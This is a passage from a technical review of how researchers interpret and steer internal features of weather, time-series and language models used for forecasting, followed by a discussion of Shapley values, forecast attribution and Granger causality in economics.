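Gu and Last also tested features that do have weather labels. To label each feature, they measured which weather variable was most unusual at the times and places where the feature was active. They then repeated the comparison with the feature's activation pattern rotated to 127 other longitudes, for the same reason as the time shifts in the previous section. They kept a label only if its match was clearly stronger than in these misaligned versions. On data with no real matches, the procedure labeled 2.7 percent of features. The procedure is more careful than a simple correlation threshold, but Gu and Last stress that the labels still show only associations.

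They picked one feature associated with convection (rising air) and one associated with vorticity (rotation) near the surface. Both processes help a tropical cyclone to strengthen, so removing either feature should weaken the storms in GraphCast's forecasts. They ran four-day forecasts of seven cyclones that had strengthened rapidly, among them Haiyan in 2013 and Ida in 2021. At every six-hour step they changed the feature within 1,500 kilometres of the storm's starting position:

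f′ = f + (α − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0)

Here f is the feature's activation, f_normal is its typical level at the same place and time of year without a storm, and α scales the difference between them. If f is 5 and f_normal is 2, an α of 0 lowers the activation to 2, an α of 1 leaves it at 5 and an α of 2 raises it to 8. Setting α to 0 removes only the extra activation that comes with the storm, so it is a milder edit than zeroing the feature.

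A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens. Removing the extra activation reduced this fall by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. For three control features, the median was less than 0.1 hPa. The vorticity feature had little effect on global error in the earlier test, so its influence seems to be concentrated around storms, as its label suggests.

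The comparison with the controls is weak evidence about the convection label. Gu and Last chose control features that were active about as often as the convection features across the globe, but inside the storms the controls were active at only about 2 percent of the convection features' level. The intervention scales down existing activation, so it barely changed the controls and could hardly have affected the storm through them. The controls show that the procedure itself does no damage, but not that the convection label identifies anything special among the features active in storms.

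To test whether a feature's label predicts the effect of removing it, the controls would have to be features that are just as active inside cyclones but have other labels, such as humidity or wind shear. Gu and Last ran another control, adding random directions of the same size as the edit, but only for a group of three convection features and not for the two single features in the main test.

Both labels also implied that removing the feature would weaken the storm, and it did in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show which feature should be called "convection" and which "vorticity". A further test could check whether the first effect of removing the convection feature is less rising air and rainfall, and whether the first effect of removing the vorticity feature is less rotation.

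It is also unclear how much the results depend on this particular SAE. Liu and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer. The feature that best matched the position of cyclones usually also matched their pressure pattern well, but in one SAE another feature matched the pressure pattern better. They also found that hundreds of features were associated with a storm's intensity, far more than with its position. A different SAE might split the information in Gu and Last's two features among several others, so removing any one of them could have a smaller effect.

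### Amplified storms and a simple correction

GraphCast tends to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the two features. They measured the error in each storm's lowest sea-level pressure against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a model with observations. With the best value of α for each storm, amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51 percent and amplifying the vorticity feature cut it by 42 percent.

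Those figures depend on hindsight, because a forecaster would not know the best α in advance. With the convection feature, an α of 1.5 halved the error for Typhoon Haishen, but an α of 3 more than tripled it.

Gu and Last therefore ran a leave-one-out test, choosing α for each storm using only the other six. They compared the results with bias correction, a standard statistical method that leaves the model itself unchanged. It averages the errors in forecast pressure for the other six storms at each point in the forecast, then corrects the seventh storm's forecast by that amount. The table gives the errors in hPa.

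| Storm | Unmodified forecast | Convection feature amplified | Vorticity feature amplified | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
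| Median | 6.40 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Amplifying the convection feature still reduced the error for five of the seven storms, but it increased the errors for Haishen and Haiyan so much that the median error rose. Amplifying the vorticity feature reduced the error for all seven. The α selected for it was 3 every time, the highest value Gu and Last tried, so a higher one might have worked better. Bias correction had the lowest median error and was the best method for four storms.

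Gu and Last point out that the comparison favors bias correction, since they fitted it only to storms that strengthened rapidly. However, they chose α from the same storms, so amplification had much the same advantage. Their better argument is that amplification changes the whole forecast storm and lets it develop from there, whereas bias correction changes only the reported pressure. They also tested amplification on five Southern Hemisphere cyclones by doubling the storm-related activation of three convection features. This reduced the error by 5 to 70 percent for four storms and raised it by 9 percent for the fifth.

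A smaller error is weak evidence for the label, though. When the forecast storm is too weak, any edit that deepens it will reduce the error up to a point, whatever the feature represents. Another of Gu and Last's experiments illustrates that accuracy and meaning can be only loosely connected. They computed how the layer's activations differed between ordinary forecasts and runs that received ERA5 weather at every step. Adding the average difference from the other six storms to a storm's forecast reduced the error in five of seven cases, while adding the storm's own difference, which should have been more relevant, reduced it in only four.

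They also looked at the cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette had identified. In forecasts of Hurricane Ida, doubling the storm-related activation of the convection or vorticity features increased the cyclone feature's total activation by up to 65 percent. The cyclone feature might draw on the convection and vorticity features inside the model. The increase could also arise because each forecast step takes the previous forecast as input, so a cyclone feature would become more active in any run where the storm had already strengthened.

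All these errors are measured against ERA5, GraphCast's training data. ERA5 is too coarse to capture the centre of an intense cyclone, and for these seven storms its lowest pressures were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast could therefore match ERA5 perfectly and still greatly underestimate the storm's intensity.

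## Whether steering a feature confirms its label

When Gu and Last amplified two weather features in GraphCast, the forecast storms deepened, as the labels suggested they would. Steering measures only how the forecast responds when someone changes a feature, so this result alone does not confirm the labels. A label such as "trend" also implies that the feature is active when a series has a trend, and that the forecast of that trend depends on the feature. Steering can change the forecast as the label suggests even if neither is true.

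### Adding a trend to a flat series

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, steered MOMENT and Chronos with directions taken from artificial series, which they generated from the formula

y(t) = a · sin(2πt/f) + mt + b

The level b varied between −30 and 30. The constant series had no wave and no slope, the rising series had a slope m between 0.5 and 1, and the sine waves had an amplitude a of 50 and a period f of 128 steps. To build a steering vector for waves, the team took the median activation over the sine series at each layer i and subtracted the median over the constant series:

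Sᵢ = median(sine) − median(constant)

They then gave the model a constant series and added λSᵢ to its activations at every layer, with a separate vector for each token.

One steering vector turned the flat output into a wave. A vector from the rising series turned it into an upward trend, and an equal mixture of the two produced a rising wave. The output was a forecast for Chronos and a reconstruction of the series for MOMENT. Multiplying a vector by −1 reversed its effect, and using means instead of medians made no visible difference. The steering strength, λ, mattered more. A value of 1 worked for MOMENT, but Chronos needed about 0.1, and values above 2 could make the output meaningless.

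Wiliński and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same magnitude. Their vectors do partly serve as controls for each other, because the wave vector produced waves and the trend vector produced trends. The outputs were therefore not just a general effect of steering.

Steering a single token did not produce the intended pattern, so the team had to steer all of them. One explanation is that the models spread a pattern such as periodicity over many positions. There is also a simpler one. In the ranges that the team lists, every sine wave has the same amplitude, period and phase, and only the level varies. The median sine activation at each position therefore describes one particular wave. If a constant series has activations close to the constant median, adding Sᵢ with λ = 1 gives

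median(constant) + [median(sine) − median(constant)] = median(sine)

The intervention has then replaced the flat series' activations with those of a sine wave, so it would be surprising if the later layers produced anything other than a sine wave. Large patches near the input have the same problem. Vectors from waves with many different periods and phases would be a harder test, because the intervention could not copy in a single wave.

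Adding a vector at every layer also makes λ hard to interpret, because λ = 1 does not mean a shift equal to the natural difference between the two kinds of series. Suppose that difference is 1 at the first layer and passes unchanged through all 24 layers of a model the size of MOMENT-Large. Every Sᵢ then equals 1, and the additions total 24λ by the last layer, so λ = 1 produces a shift 24 times the natural difference. The true figure will differ because real layers change what passes through them.

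The team also tried steering on real heartbeat recordings. A classifier that used MOMENT's activations had correctly labeled 30 recordings as normal. After the team added the difference between typical abnormal and typical normal activations to the activations for these recordings, the classifier labeled all 30 as abnormal. This result was close to guaranteed, because the classifier had learned to separate the two groups by their activations, and steering moved the activations from the normal group toward the abnormal one.

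### Producing an effect and normally producing it

A steering vector computed as a difference of medians contains everything that distinguishes the two kinds of series. For instance, a series that rises steadily from zero ends at twice its average, while a constant series ends at its average. A "trend" vector will therefore include the high final value as well as the slope, and either could raise the forecast.

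Even a single feature that reliably produces a trend may have another job. Suppose a model forecasts next month's change in a series by adding two units:

h₁ = average monthly change over the past year

h₂ = half of last month's fall if the fall exceeded 5 points, otherwise 0

forecast change = h₁ + h₂

Unit h₁ continues trends, and h₂ predicts a partial rebound after a sharp drop. The table shows the effect of changing one unit at a time.

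| Series and intervention | Original forecast change | After changing h₁ | After changing h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat series, add 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flat series, subtract 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Series rising by 0.7 a month, set unit to zero | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flat series that has just fallen by 6, set unit to zero | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Steering the two units gives identical results in both directions. A researcher who had labeled h₂ "upward trend" would find that adding to it produces an upward trend every time. The researcher would discover the mistake only by removing h₂ while the model forecasts a series that is really rising, and seeing that the forecast stays the same.

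In a model like this one, a unit's contribution to a forecast is its activation multiplied by the forecast's sensitivity to that activation. Steering measures the sensitivity, which is 1 for both units. The activation has to be measured on ordinary inputs, and for h₂ it is zero on a rising series.

The same question arises for the market crashes in *time2time*. Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues took 128-day windows of the NASDAQ-100 stock index from three calm periods and three crashes. In Chronos and in Toto, another time-series foundation model, they transplanted the average and spread of the activations from one window to another. Crash statistics made the forecasts for calm periods fall sharply, and calm statistics made the forecasts for crash periods more stable. The team concludes that the models have learned the concept of a market crash. They also conclude that the models have learned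 its severity, because a transplant from 2000 caused deeper falls than one from 2008, and one from 2020 caused milder falls.

The two-way result is good evidence that these statistics can control the forecast. It is weaker evidence for the label "crash", because a crash window also contains falling prices and large daily movements, and a model that tracked only those would respond the same way. The 2020 window runs until 6 June, by which time the index had recovered most of its losses, so the window's milder effect may reflect the recovery rather than a milder crash. A transplant from an equally volatile period without an overall fall would help separate these explanations.

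### From economic labels to forecast contributions

The most detailed attempt to connect labels, forecasts and steering in economics is the study in which Chen and colleagues scanned Gemma-2-9B-IT with an SAE. They matched features to their 46 topics with a score based on A, a feature's average activation on a topic's sample phrases. They subtracted the feature's average over all topics, set negative results to zero, and converted the rest to shares π that add up to 1. The feature went to the topic with the highest score

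s = A · π

For example, a feature might average 6 on phrases about inflation, 2 on monetary policy and 0 on the other 44 topics. Its shares are then 0.76 and 0.24, and its scores are 4.6 for inflation and 0.5 for monetary policy, so its label is "Inflation". The team dropped features whose shares were spread over many topics. Within each topic, they kept the highest-scoring features until these made up 80 percent of the total score, which left 7,278 features.

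One team checked its feature labels by steering the top three features for each topic, one at a time, while asking the model for three financial or economic concepts. Features for "Derivatives" produced words such as "option" and "call", and the vocabulary matched the label for nearly every topic. Since the prompt never changed, the 46 topics serve as controls for one another. The experiment shows that the features influence the model's choice of words, but not whether they play a part in forecasts, which the team examined using gradient attribution.

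The output of interest was ℓ, the log ratio of "increase" to "decrease". For feature j and article a, the contribution is

c = Σ z · ∂ℓ/∂z

where z is the feature's activation at one token and the sum runs over all tokens in the article. The team averaged these contributions over each month's articles and combined them into topics, giving more weight to features with higher labeling scores. Corporate-finance topics accounted for 61 percent of the total size of the contributions to forecasts of business investment. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, topics about financial markets and instruments led with 31 percent.

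Unlike steering, this formula includes the activation, so a feature that is inactive on an article contributes nothing to the forecast for that article. But the percentages cover only the labeled features, a small part of the SAE. The contributions are also estimates from gradients, and the team did not check them by removing features and rerunning the forecasts.

### Risk aversion by prompt and by feature

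Chen and colleagues then asked the model to choose between a US stock fund and Treasury bonds. They tried to make it more risk-averse either by telling it to be "10%", "20%" or "30%" more risk-averse or by increasing a feature whose public label is "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Both methods raised the probability of choosing Treasuries, but the change was smooth with steering and came in sudden jumps with the prompts.

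Much of this smoothness comes from how the team set the strength of the push. They chose a target probability and calculated the push needed to reach it:

push = (target log-odds − original log-odds) / g

The rate at which the log-odds of choosing Treasuries change as the feature increases is g. If the original probability is 20 percent and the target is 60 percent, the log-odds have to rise by 1.79. The formula then gives a push of about 90 for the caution feature if its g is 0.02, and about −179 for an unrelated feature with a g of −0.01. Both pushes will bring the probability close to 60 percent as long as the response is roughly linear. This method would therefore produce a smooth curve for almost any feature with some influence on the answer. Evidence for the label would have to come from the sign of g and from a comparison with the pushes that other features need, but the team tested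 no random or unrelated features. They also didn't calibrate the prompts in this way, so their comparison of the two methods was uneven.

The safe investment was also the second option in every version of the question, so a feature that favored the answer "2" would have passed the steering test. Swapping the options would have ruled this out.

A better test used questions for which risk aversion should not matter. In one, the model chose between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million. Steering the feature never changed the model's correct choice, but strong enough prompts made it pick the worse project. This is evidence that the feature is more specific than the prompt, and it counts against a strong preference for "2", because the correct answer was "1". It would be more convincing if the model's original answers to both questions had been equally probable. A push that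 raises a probability from 50 to 95 percent would lower one of 99.9 percent only to about 98 percent, so the model would still almost always choose correctly.

Chen and colleagues attribute the prompt's failure to "concept leakage". In the investment question, the prompt also changed the activation of other topics, in one case by about half as much as it changed risk aversion. They did not make the same measurement for steering. Adding one feature's direction leaves other concepts unchanged at that layer almost by definition, but many of them may still change in later layers. Measuring all the topics at a later layer under both methods would give a fairer comparison.

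### Correcting an error without finding its cause

In the same study, the model's forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professional forecasters. The gap was largest in the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted higher rates. Its response to a question about a crisis caused by a housing bubble was that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills and push up the rate. This is backwards, since higher demand raises a bill's price and lowers its rate. Chen and colleagues increased the feature most closely associated with "Quantitative Easing" by 100 for every article and month. The model then predicted falling rates in 2008, roughly in line with the professionals, and its output included the point that central banks cut rates in a crisis.

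The experiment shows that the feature can lower the forecast. The team also describes the original error as a failure to consider the central bank's response, which the feature supplied. That would require the feature to have been too weak in 2008. Suppose each unit of the feature lowers ℓ by 0.05, and ℓ was 1 for a typical 2008 article, so the model leaned toward an increase. A push of 100 lowers ℓ to −4 and reverses the forecast. But if the feature averaged 1 on these articles and 4 on articles for which the model correctly predicted a fall, the shortfall of 3 accounts for only 0.15 of the error, and almost all of the error would have had another cause.

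To find the cause, the team could compare each feature's contribution on the 2008 articles with its contribution on similar articles that the model got right. They could then take the features whose contributions differ most, set them to their values on the similar articles, and see how much of the error disappears. A feature for investors' flight to safety might matter more than one for central banks.

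The model's new explanation is weak evidence about the cause. Elsewhere in the study, when the team asked the model which topics mattered to its forecasts, its answers for the Treasury bill rate did not correlate significantly with the attribution scores. The explanation also refers to cuts in short-term rates, while quantitative easing usually means large-scale bond purchases. A label such as "central bank support" would fit the result just as well.

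The study's other correction concerns optimism. The model classified 2.1 million overnight news alerts about US companies as good or bad for the share price. It called 67.6 percent of them good, although returns were positive in only 48.7 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues steered a feature associated with positive sentiment in both directions:

| Push | Share of alerts classified as good | Average daily return, good news | Average daily return, bad news |
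|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 1.01% | −0.76% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 0.89% | −1.11% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

A portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its volatility) of 4.24 without steering. Pushing the feature down raised this to 4.51. Telling the model to be less optimistic was far less useful, because the model then classified almost no news as good.

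The steady response to steering in both directions is the best evidence in the study that a labeled feature influences a financial forecast. It does not show that the feature originally made the model optimistic. The team interprets steering as moving the threshold for calling news good, and a researcher can do that without changing the model, for example by requiring a 60 percent probability of "good" instead of 50 percent. If a stricter threshold also raised the Sharpe ratio to 4.51, the gain would reveal little about the feature. The team cites research that traces such optimism to the final stages of training. Comparing the feature's contribution before and after those stages would test whether the feature helps cause the optimism.

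Chen and colleagues also assume that steering does not change how much the model relies on remembered outcomes, in which case leakage would affect all the portfolios equally. Other experiments show that this assumption needs checking.

### Five plausible features, one that worked

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for features that control whether a language model uses knowledge of later events. They gave Gemma 3 27B old prediction-market questions and the date each market opened. They counted an answer as aware of the date if it matched the outcome the market favored at the time, and as look-ahead bias if it matched the eventual outcome instead. They ranked the SAE's features by how differently they activated in the two cases and discarded those that seemed to reflect quirks of the data.

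Five candidate features remained, two for awareness of the date and three for look-ahead bias. All had suitable public labels, such as "years and subsequent events". Steering them did not reliably change the answers to the market questions. The team then asked the model to predict companies' acquisition targets and the sources of drug companies' growth, using only information from before a given date. Amplifying one of the five features, labeled "by and before", substantially reduced the model's use of later information. The other four, including the one labeled "years and subsequent events", did not help.

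Steering succeeded for only one of the five features, which suggests that a difference in activation and a fitting label are poor predictors of what steering will do, although five features are too few to estimate a rate. The failures also don't prove that the model does not use the look-ahead features, because other features may carry the same information.

Merchant and Levy kept only steering interventions that left the model with at least 90 percent of its original score on two tests of general ability. Even this filter did not guarantee the right interpretation. Steering one feature in another model, Qwen, reduced the measured look-ahead bias, but apparently because the model could no longer identify which period it was supposed to be in. The team therefore calls the feature "time-confused" rather than aware of the date.

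### A heatwave feature and an untested typhoon feature

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, applied a new kind of SAE, KAN-SAE, to the weather model SONNY. Each feature learns its own response curve, so it can stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply in extreme conditions. One feature was most active over the western Pacific on 14 September 2018, close to Typhoon Mangkhut. Another peaked over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. Cheon writes in the abstract that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but the paper's steering experiment uses only the heatwave feature, so the evidence for the typhoon label is only correlational.

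Cheon steered the heatwave feature by adding up to 2 units of its direction to the activations on five days of the 2019 heatwave. The 24-hour forecast for Europe became warmer by an average of 1.42 degrees Celsius, and by more than 3 degrees in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The response was almost perfectly linear, and the forecast changed little elsewhere.

A heatwave feature should do this, but so should a feature for temperature in general or for summer sunshine over land. Cheon did not test other features for comparison, ordinary days or negative pushes. The linear response is not surprising either, because the edit came at the network's last full-width block, with little computation left to make the response nonlinear. The limited area of warming would be informative if Cheon pushed the feature equally all over the globe, but almost automatic if the push was only over Europe,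 and it is unclear from the description which Cheon did.

Surface pressure fell as the feature increased, which Cheon interprets as the low pressure that can form over hot ground. If pressure had risen, the high-pressure system behind the heatwave would have explained the rise equally well. A change in pressure can support the label only if the researcher predicts its direction beforehand.

### What a convincing test contains

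A convincing steering test must show that the effect is specific to the feature, which requires more closely matched controls than Gu and Last used for their storms. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a well-designed comparison, though it involves activation patching rather than labeled features. The researchers took activations from series that followed either the same rule as the target series or the opposite rule, and patched them into TimesFM 2.5. Same-rule activations gave better forecasts than opposite-rule activations in all 324 comparisons, across three layers, three strengths and 18 test conditions. At the main setting, they also gave better forecasts than activations from series with a shuffled history. The team had chosen that setting on separate data, so these results could not have influenced the choice.

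To test a label, researchers also need to steer the feature in both directions and at several strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small language model whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong positive steering reduced that share to zero. At half that strength, the model often sounded like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of its answers were fully coherent. Testing only one strength could have led to a very different conclusion about the label.

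Those pushes were large, at roughly a third and two-thirds of the typical length of the whole activation. Smaller pushes are better evidence of the model's ordinary behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used smaller ones, moving features in four language models by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. It tested the features with the largest discovery coefficients, which are scores meant to find the features that matter for a task. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect, and the coefficients had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the model.

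Steering and ablation results should agree. Steering Cheon's heatwave feature warmed the forecast for Europe by about 0.7 degrees per unit. If the feature's activation was 1.5 on the hottest day, removing it should cool that day's forecast by about 1.1 degrees. If the forecast stays just as hot, the feature can add heat, but the forecast of this heatwave doesn't depend on it.

Before rejecting the label, the researcher should also try suppressing related features together. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tire when any one of three features was suppressed. Suppressing all three turned the same instructions into sentences full of placeholders. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers when the three features were suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations just as much.

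## Whether explaining a forecast explains the economy

Even if a feature's label passed every test so far, it would describe only the model, and economists usually want to explain the economy. They mostly divide a forecast into contributions from the model's inputs, such as oil prices and wages, whereas the gradient attribution in the previous section credited forecasts to internal features. Economists then often describe the largest contributions as "drivers" of inflation. Calling oil prices a driver could mean that they raised the forecast or that they raised inflation itself.

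### Dividing a forecast between two inputs

The most popular way to calculate these contributions is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In forecasting, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this forecast and the model's average forecast. The researcher adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the expected forecast when it joins. With M inputs, the value of input i is

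φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of inputs that come before i, and v(S) is the expected forecast when only the inputs in S are available.

Suppose a model's average inflation forecast is 2 percent. This month the expected forecast is 3 percent with only the oil price available, 2.5 percent with only wage growth, and 5 percent with both.

| Order | Oil price adds | Wage growth adds |
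|---|---|---|
| Oil price first | 1 | 2 |
| Wage growth first | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The two values add up to 3 points, the full difference between 5 and 2. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) gives this property as one reason the method appeals to economists, since it leaves no part of the forecast unexplained.

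### Credit for an input the model doesn't use

A model that takes two inputs needs values for both, so to calculate v(S), the researcher fills in any missing inputs with many different values and averages the forecasts. The *interventional* (or marginal) version draws those values from the whole data set, regardless of the available inputs' values. The *conditional* (or observational) version draws them only from cases that match the available inputs.

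The choice matters for the interest-rate model from earlier, in which the forecast is 0.8 times growth, inflation has a weight of zero, and the two correlate at 0.9. Suppose both are now one standard deviation above their means, so the forecast is 0.8. With only inflation available, the interventional version uses average growth, which is 0, and expects a forecast of 0. The conditional version uses months with equally high inflation. Growth averages 0.9 in those months, so it expects a forecast of 0.72. The Shapley value of inflation is then

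interventional: ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0.8) = 0

conditional: ½(0.72 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0.8) = 0.36

The conditional version gives 45 percent of the credit to an input that a programmer could delete without changing a single forecast.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version is a mistake. They say a model's inputs cause its output, so an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others alone. This requires no theory of how growth and inflation affect each other, because a researcher can feed the model any numbers. They also note that the creators of SHAP, the best-known software for these values, defined them conditionally but used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version should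 be the definition.

Supporters of the conditional version object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as high inflation in a deep recession. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also reports the argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values require the researcher to model how the inputs depend on one another. A mistake there changes the explanation even though the forecasting model is the same. The dispute is not settled, though *Computing Conditional Shapley Values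 Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the interventional version aside.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose, and they prefer interventional values for explaining a particular model. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and set the highest-ranked inputs to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional value of an input is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the mean, which is how much the prediction changes when the input is set to its mean. The experiment also measured only predicted risk, and an applicant who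 closes a bank account to get a better score may be no more likely to repay.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues prefer conditional values for learning about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because a gene that the lasso had dropped still received credit through the genes it correlated with. This helps researchers decide which genes to test next. But a gene outside the 40 also receives credit if it correlates with one of them, so researchers still need an experiment to find out whether a gene with a high value affects the response.

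*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which also credits an input for its indirect effects through other inputs. In the rate model, these depend on why growth and inflation correlate:

| Version | Credit to growth | Credit to inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Causal, if inflation drives growth | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Causal, if demand drives both | 0.80 | 0 |

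If inflation drives growth, setting inflation to 1 raises growth to 0.9 on average, and the forecast rises with it, but if demand drives both, setting inflation leaves growth unchanged. The data could look identical in the two cases, so the researcher has to get the causal structure from another source. Even this version explains only the forecast, since the calculation doesn't include the interest rate that the central bank went on to set.

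### Shapley values in macroeconomics

Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, brings in the actual outcomes. Joseph, an economist at the Bank of England, regresses them on the Shapley values:

yᵢ = φ₀ + Σ βₖφₖ(xᵢ) + error

Here yᵢ is the outcome for observation i, and φₖ(xᵢ) is the contribution of input k to the forecast. If growth adds 0.8 points to a rate forecast but the actual rate tends to rise by only 0.4, the coefficient β for growth is 0.5. A coefficient near 1 means the model has learned the input's predictive contribution well, and one near 0 means the contribution is noise. The test checks whether β is above zero.

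The test is valid only if the researcher trains the model on one sample and runs the regression on another, and if the model's error shrinks fast enough as the training sample grows. If the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−ξ), where m is the size of the training sample, the test sample can contain at most m^(2ξ) observations. With 10,000 training observations and ξ = ¼, the limit is only 100. Joseph addresses this by rotating the two samples through the data, taking the median result and doubling the p-values.

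Joseph describes his Shapley values as conditional, but he fills in missing inputs from a background data set regardless of the values of the available ones, which is the interventional version. He acknowledges that this assumes independent inputs and suggests that the assumption matters little if the interactions between inputs are small. But inputs can be correlated even when a model has no interactions, as in the rate model, whose inputs have a correlation of 0.9.

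A significant coefficient shows that an input's contribution helps predict the outcome. Joseph applies the method to randomized experiments, where random assignment justifies a causal reading, but macroeconomic history has very little random assignment.

In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (2021), Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues trained several models on data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016 to predict banking crises one or two years ahead. The study is probably the best-known use of Shapley values in macroeconomics. The best model, a large collection of decision trees, correctly flagged 80 percent of the pre-crisis years and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the others, compared with 31 percent for logistic regression. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant when they trained the models only on past data. Credit growth and the slope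 of the yield curve, both domestic and global, had the largest Shapley values. Global credit growth made little difference until it reached about 3 percent a year, after which the predicted risk rose sharply.

Bluwstein and colleagues write that the predictors "should not necessarily be seen as triggers" for a crisis, and treat them as signs of vulnerability. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* goes further in a set of slides. Its Shapley values show that the share of prices that change in a month is important for forecasting inflation. It presents this as support for the theory that firms change prices when large shocks make the old ones too costly to keep. The finding fits the theory, but the share of price changes could help forecast inflation for other reasons, so the theory also needs evidence about why firms changed their prices.

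### Forecasts as weighted sums of past episodes

A macroeconomic data set may have 150 correlated inputs, and dividing credit for a forecast among them can leave each with a small and unstable share. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2025) instead attributes a forecast to past episodes, and shows that many models' forecasts are weighted sums of the outcomes in the training data.

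The simplest case is ridge regression. Suppose it forecasts inflation from the oil price, both measured as distances from their averages. The weight on past episode t is

wₜ = x_now · xₜ / (Σx² + λ)

where x is the oil price and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. If the oil price is now 2 and λ is 1, three past episodes contribute as follows:

| Episode | Oil price | Inflation | Weight | Contribution |
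|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | −2 | −3 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

The forecast is 3.4, the same as the usual calculation of multiplying the regression coefficient, 1.7, by the oil price, 2. Episode C raises the forecast because it is the opposite of the present, with cheap oil and low inflation. For a neural network with a linear last layer, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply the same formula to the outputs of the layer before it. They hold the earlier layers fixed, so the weights on the episodes don't show what the network would forecast if someone retrained it without one of them.

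The method can show when a model relies on a poor historical comparison. Inflation in the third quarter of 2020 was 4.5 percent, but all the models tested had forecast lower rates, some as low as −5 percent. The models had put very large weights on the 2008 financial crisis, when oil prices also collapsed. Some had also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, which pushed their forecasts down further. In early 2021, the models that forecast inflation only slightly above 2 percent drew mainly on the years before the pandemic, while two others drew more on the 1970s. By the time inflation peaked in 2022, all the models put large weights on the 1970s.

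An analyst can check whether such an analogy is sensible, which is harder to do with a list of 150 coefficients. But similar inputs need not have similar causes. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say the weights on the 1970s reflect energy shocks, supply problems and loose monetary policy. All three were present in the 1970s, so an analyst can't separate them using the weights alone. Some of the models also wrongly predicted a sharp contraction in 2022 because interest rates were rising as they had before earlier recessions.

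### Granger causality and forecast necessity

Economists say that a series x *Granger-causes* a series y if past values of x improve forecasts of y beyond what past values of y, and any other series in the model, already provide. The term describes predictive usefulness, though it sounds like a claim about causation. Clive Granger introduced the idea, and his later simulations with Newbold showed how easily slowly changing series can appear related when they are not.

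If a central bank raises interest rates ahead of inflation, a Granger causality test can make the increases look like a cause of that inflation. The test can also miss a real cause. If a central bank offset every foreseeable change in inflation, only unpredictable changes would remain, so its interest rate would not help forecast inflation even though it kept inflation stable.

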